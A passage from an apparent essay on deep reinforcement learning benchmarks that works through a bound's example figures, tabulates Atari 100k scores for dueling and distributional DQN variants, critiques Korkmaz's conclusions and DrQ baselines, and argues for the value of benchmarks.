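where $d$ is the number of features and $\mathcal{I}$ measures how badly they can represent the Bellman update. Take a small model with $d = 10$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.1$, and a large one with $d = 100$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.001$. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives about 4,200 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one. After a million, it gives about 326,000 and 110,000, so the order has reversed. The theorem proves that such reversals can happen in the worst case, but it doesn't predict when they will happen with deep networks.

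Korkmaz compared older algorithms on the 100,000-step benchmark. The dueling network estimates a state's value and the advantages of its actions separately. C51, QR-DQN and IQN learn whole distributions of returns and did better in long training. A score of 1 equals a human player's score.

| Algorithm | Median over games | Mean over games |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 |
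| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 |

Korkmaz concludes that the simple dueling network is much better than the distributional methods when data are scarce. The medians support this, but C51, one of the distributional methods, has a slightly higher mean than dueling. The settings may also have favoured dueling, because Korkmaz took them from DrQ, an agent built on a dueling network. Tuning each algorithm separately could change the ranking.

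Korkmaz's point about missing baselines is stronger. The original DrQ paper reported a gain of 82% over a version of Rainbow adapted to short training. Korkmaz puts the gain over the plain dueling network at only 11%, and a later reproduction of DrQ did worse than the dueling network. The short benchmark is still used, for instance in the 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues. Agents get so little experience in it that they have to reuse each transition many times, so the benchmark partly measures how well they tolerate a high replay ratio.

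### The case for benchmarks

There is a good case for continuing to use benchmarks, much of which Castro makes himself. Professional designers made the Atari games for people to enjoy, so RL researchers could not shape them to suit a favoured method. The games vary widely, and reviewers know them well enough to notice an odd result. Researchers have also added versions with continuous actions, hidden information and several players. Common tasks also let researchers check each other's claims, as Van Hasselt and colleagues did when they retuned Rainbow.

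Large benchmarks also guard against explanations that work only in toy problems. In his sceptical 2018 essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan doubted that his criticisms of deep RL would apply to smaller problems. If he was right, a researcher who studies only small grids could miss the failures that matter most. But Castro cites work in which carefully designed experiments on small environments gave insights that transferred to the full Atari collection.

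A better benchmark score can be useful even if nobody can explain it, provided the new task resembles the benchmark. People who need a robot to walk can then adopt resets or normalisation without first settling whether lost plasticity or diverging values made them necessary. When the new task differs, they can't tell from the score alone whether a method will still help. Layer normalisation, for example, went from essential to harmful in the move from simulated dogs to robot arms.

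Benchmarks can also test explanations directly if researchers look at individual games. For example, the claim that diverging values cause failure predicts which games should improve when the values are limited, and which should not. With a collection of about 60 games, researchers can check many such predictions, but an average over all the games would hide most of the wrong ones.
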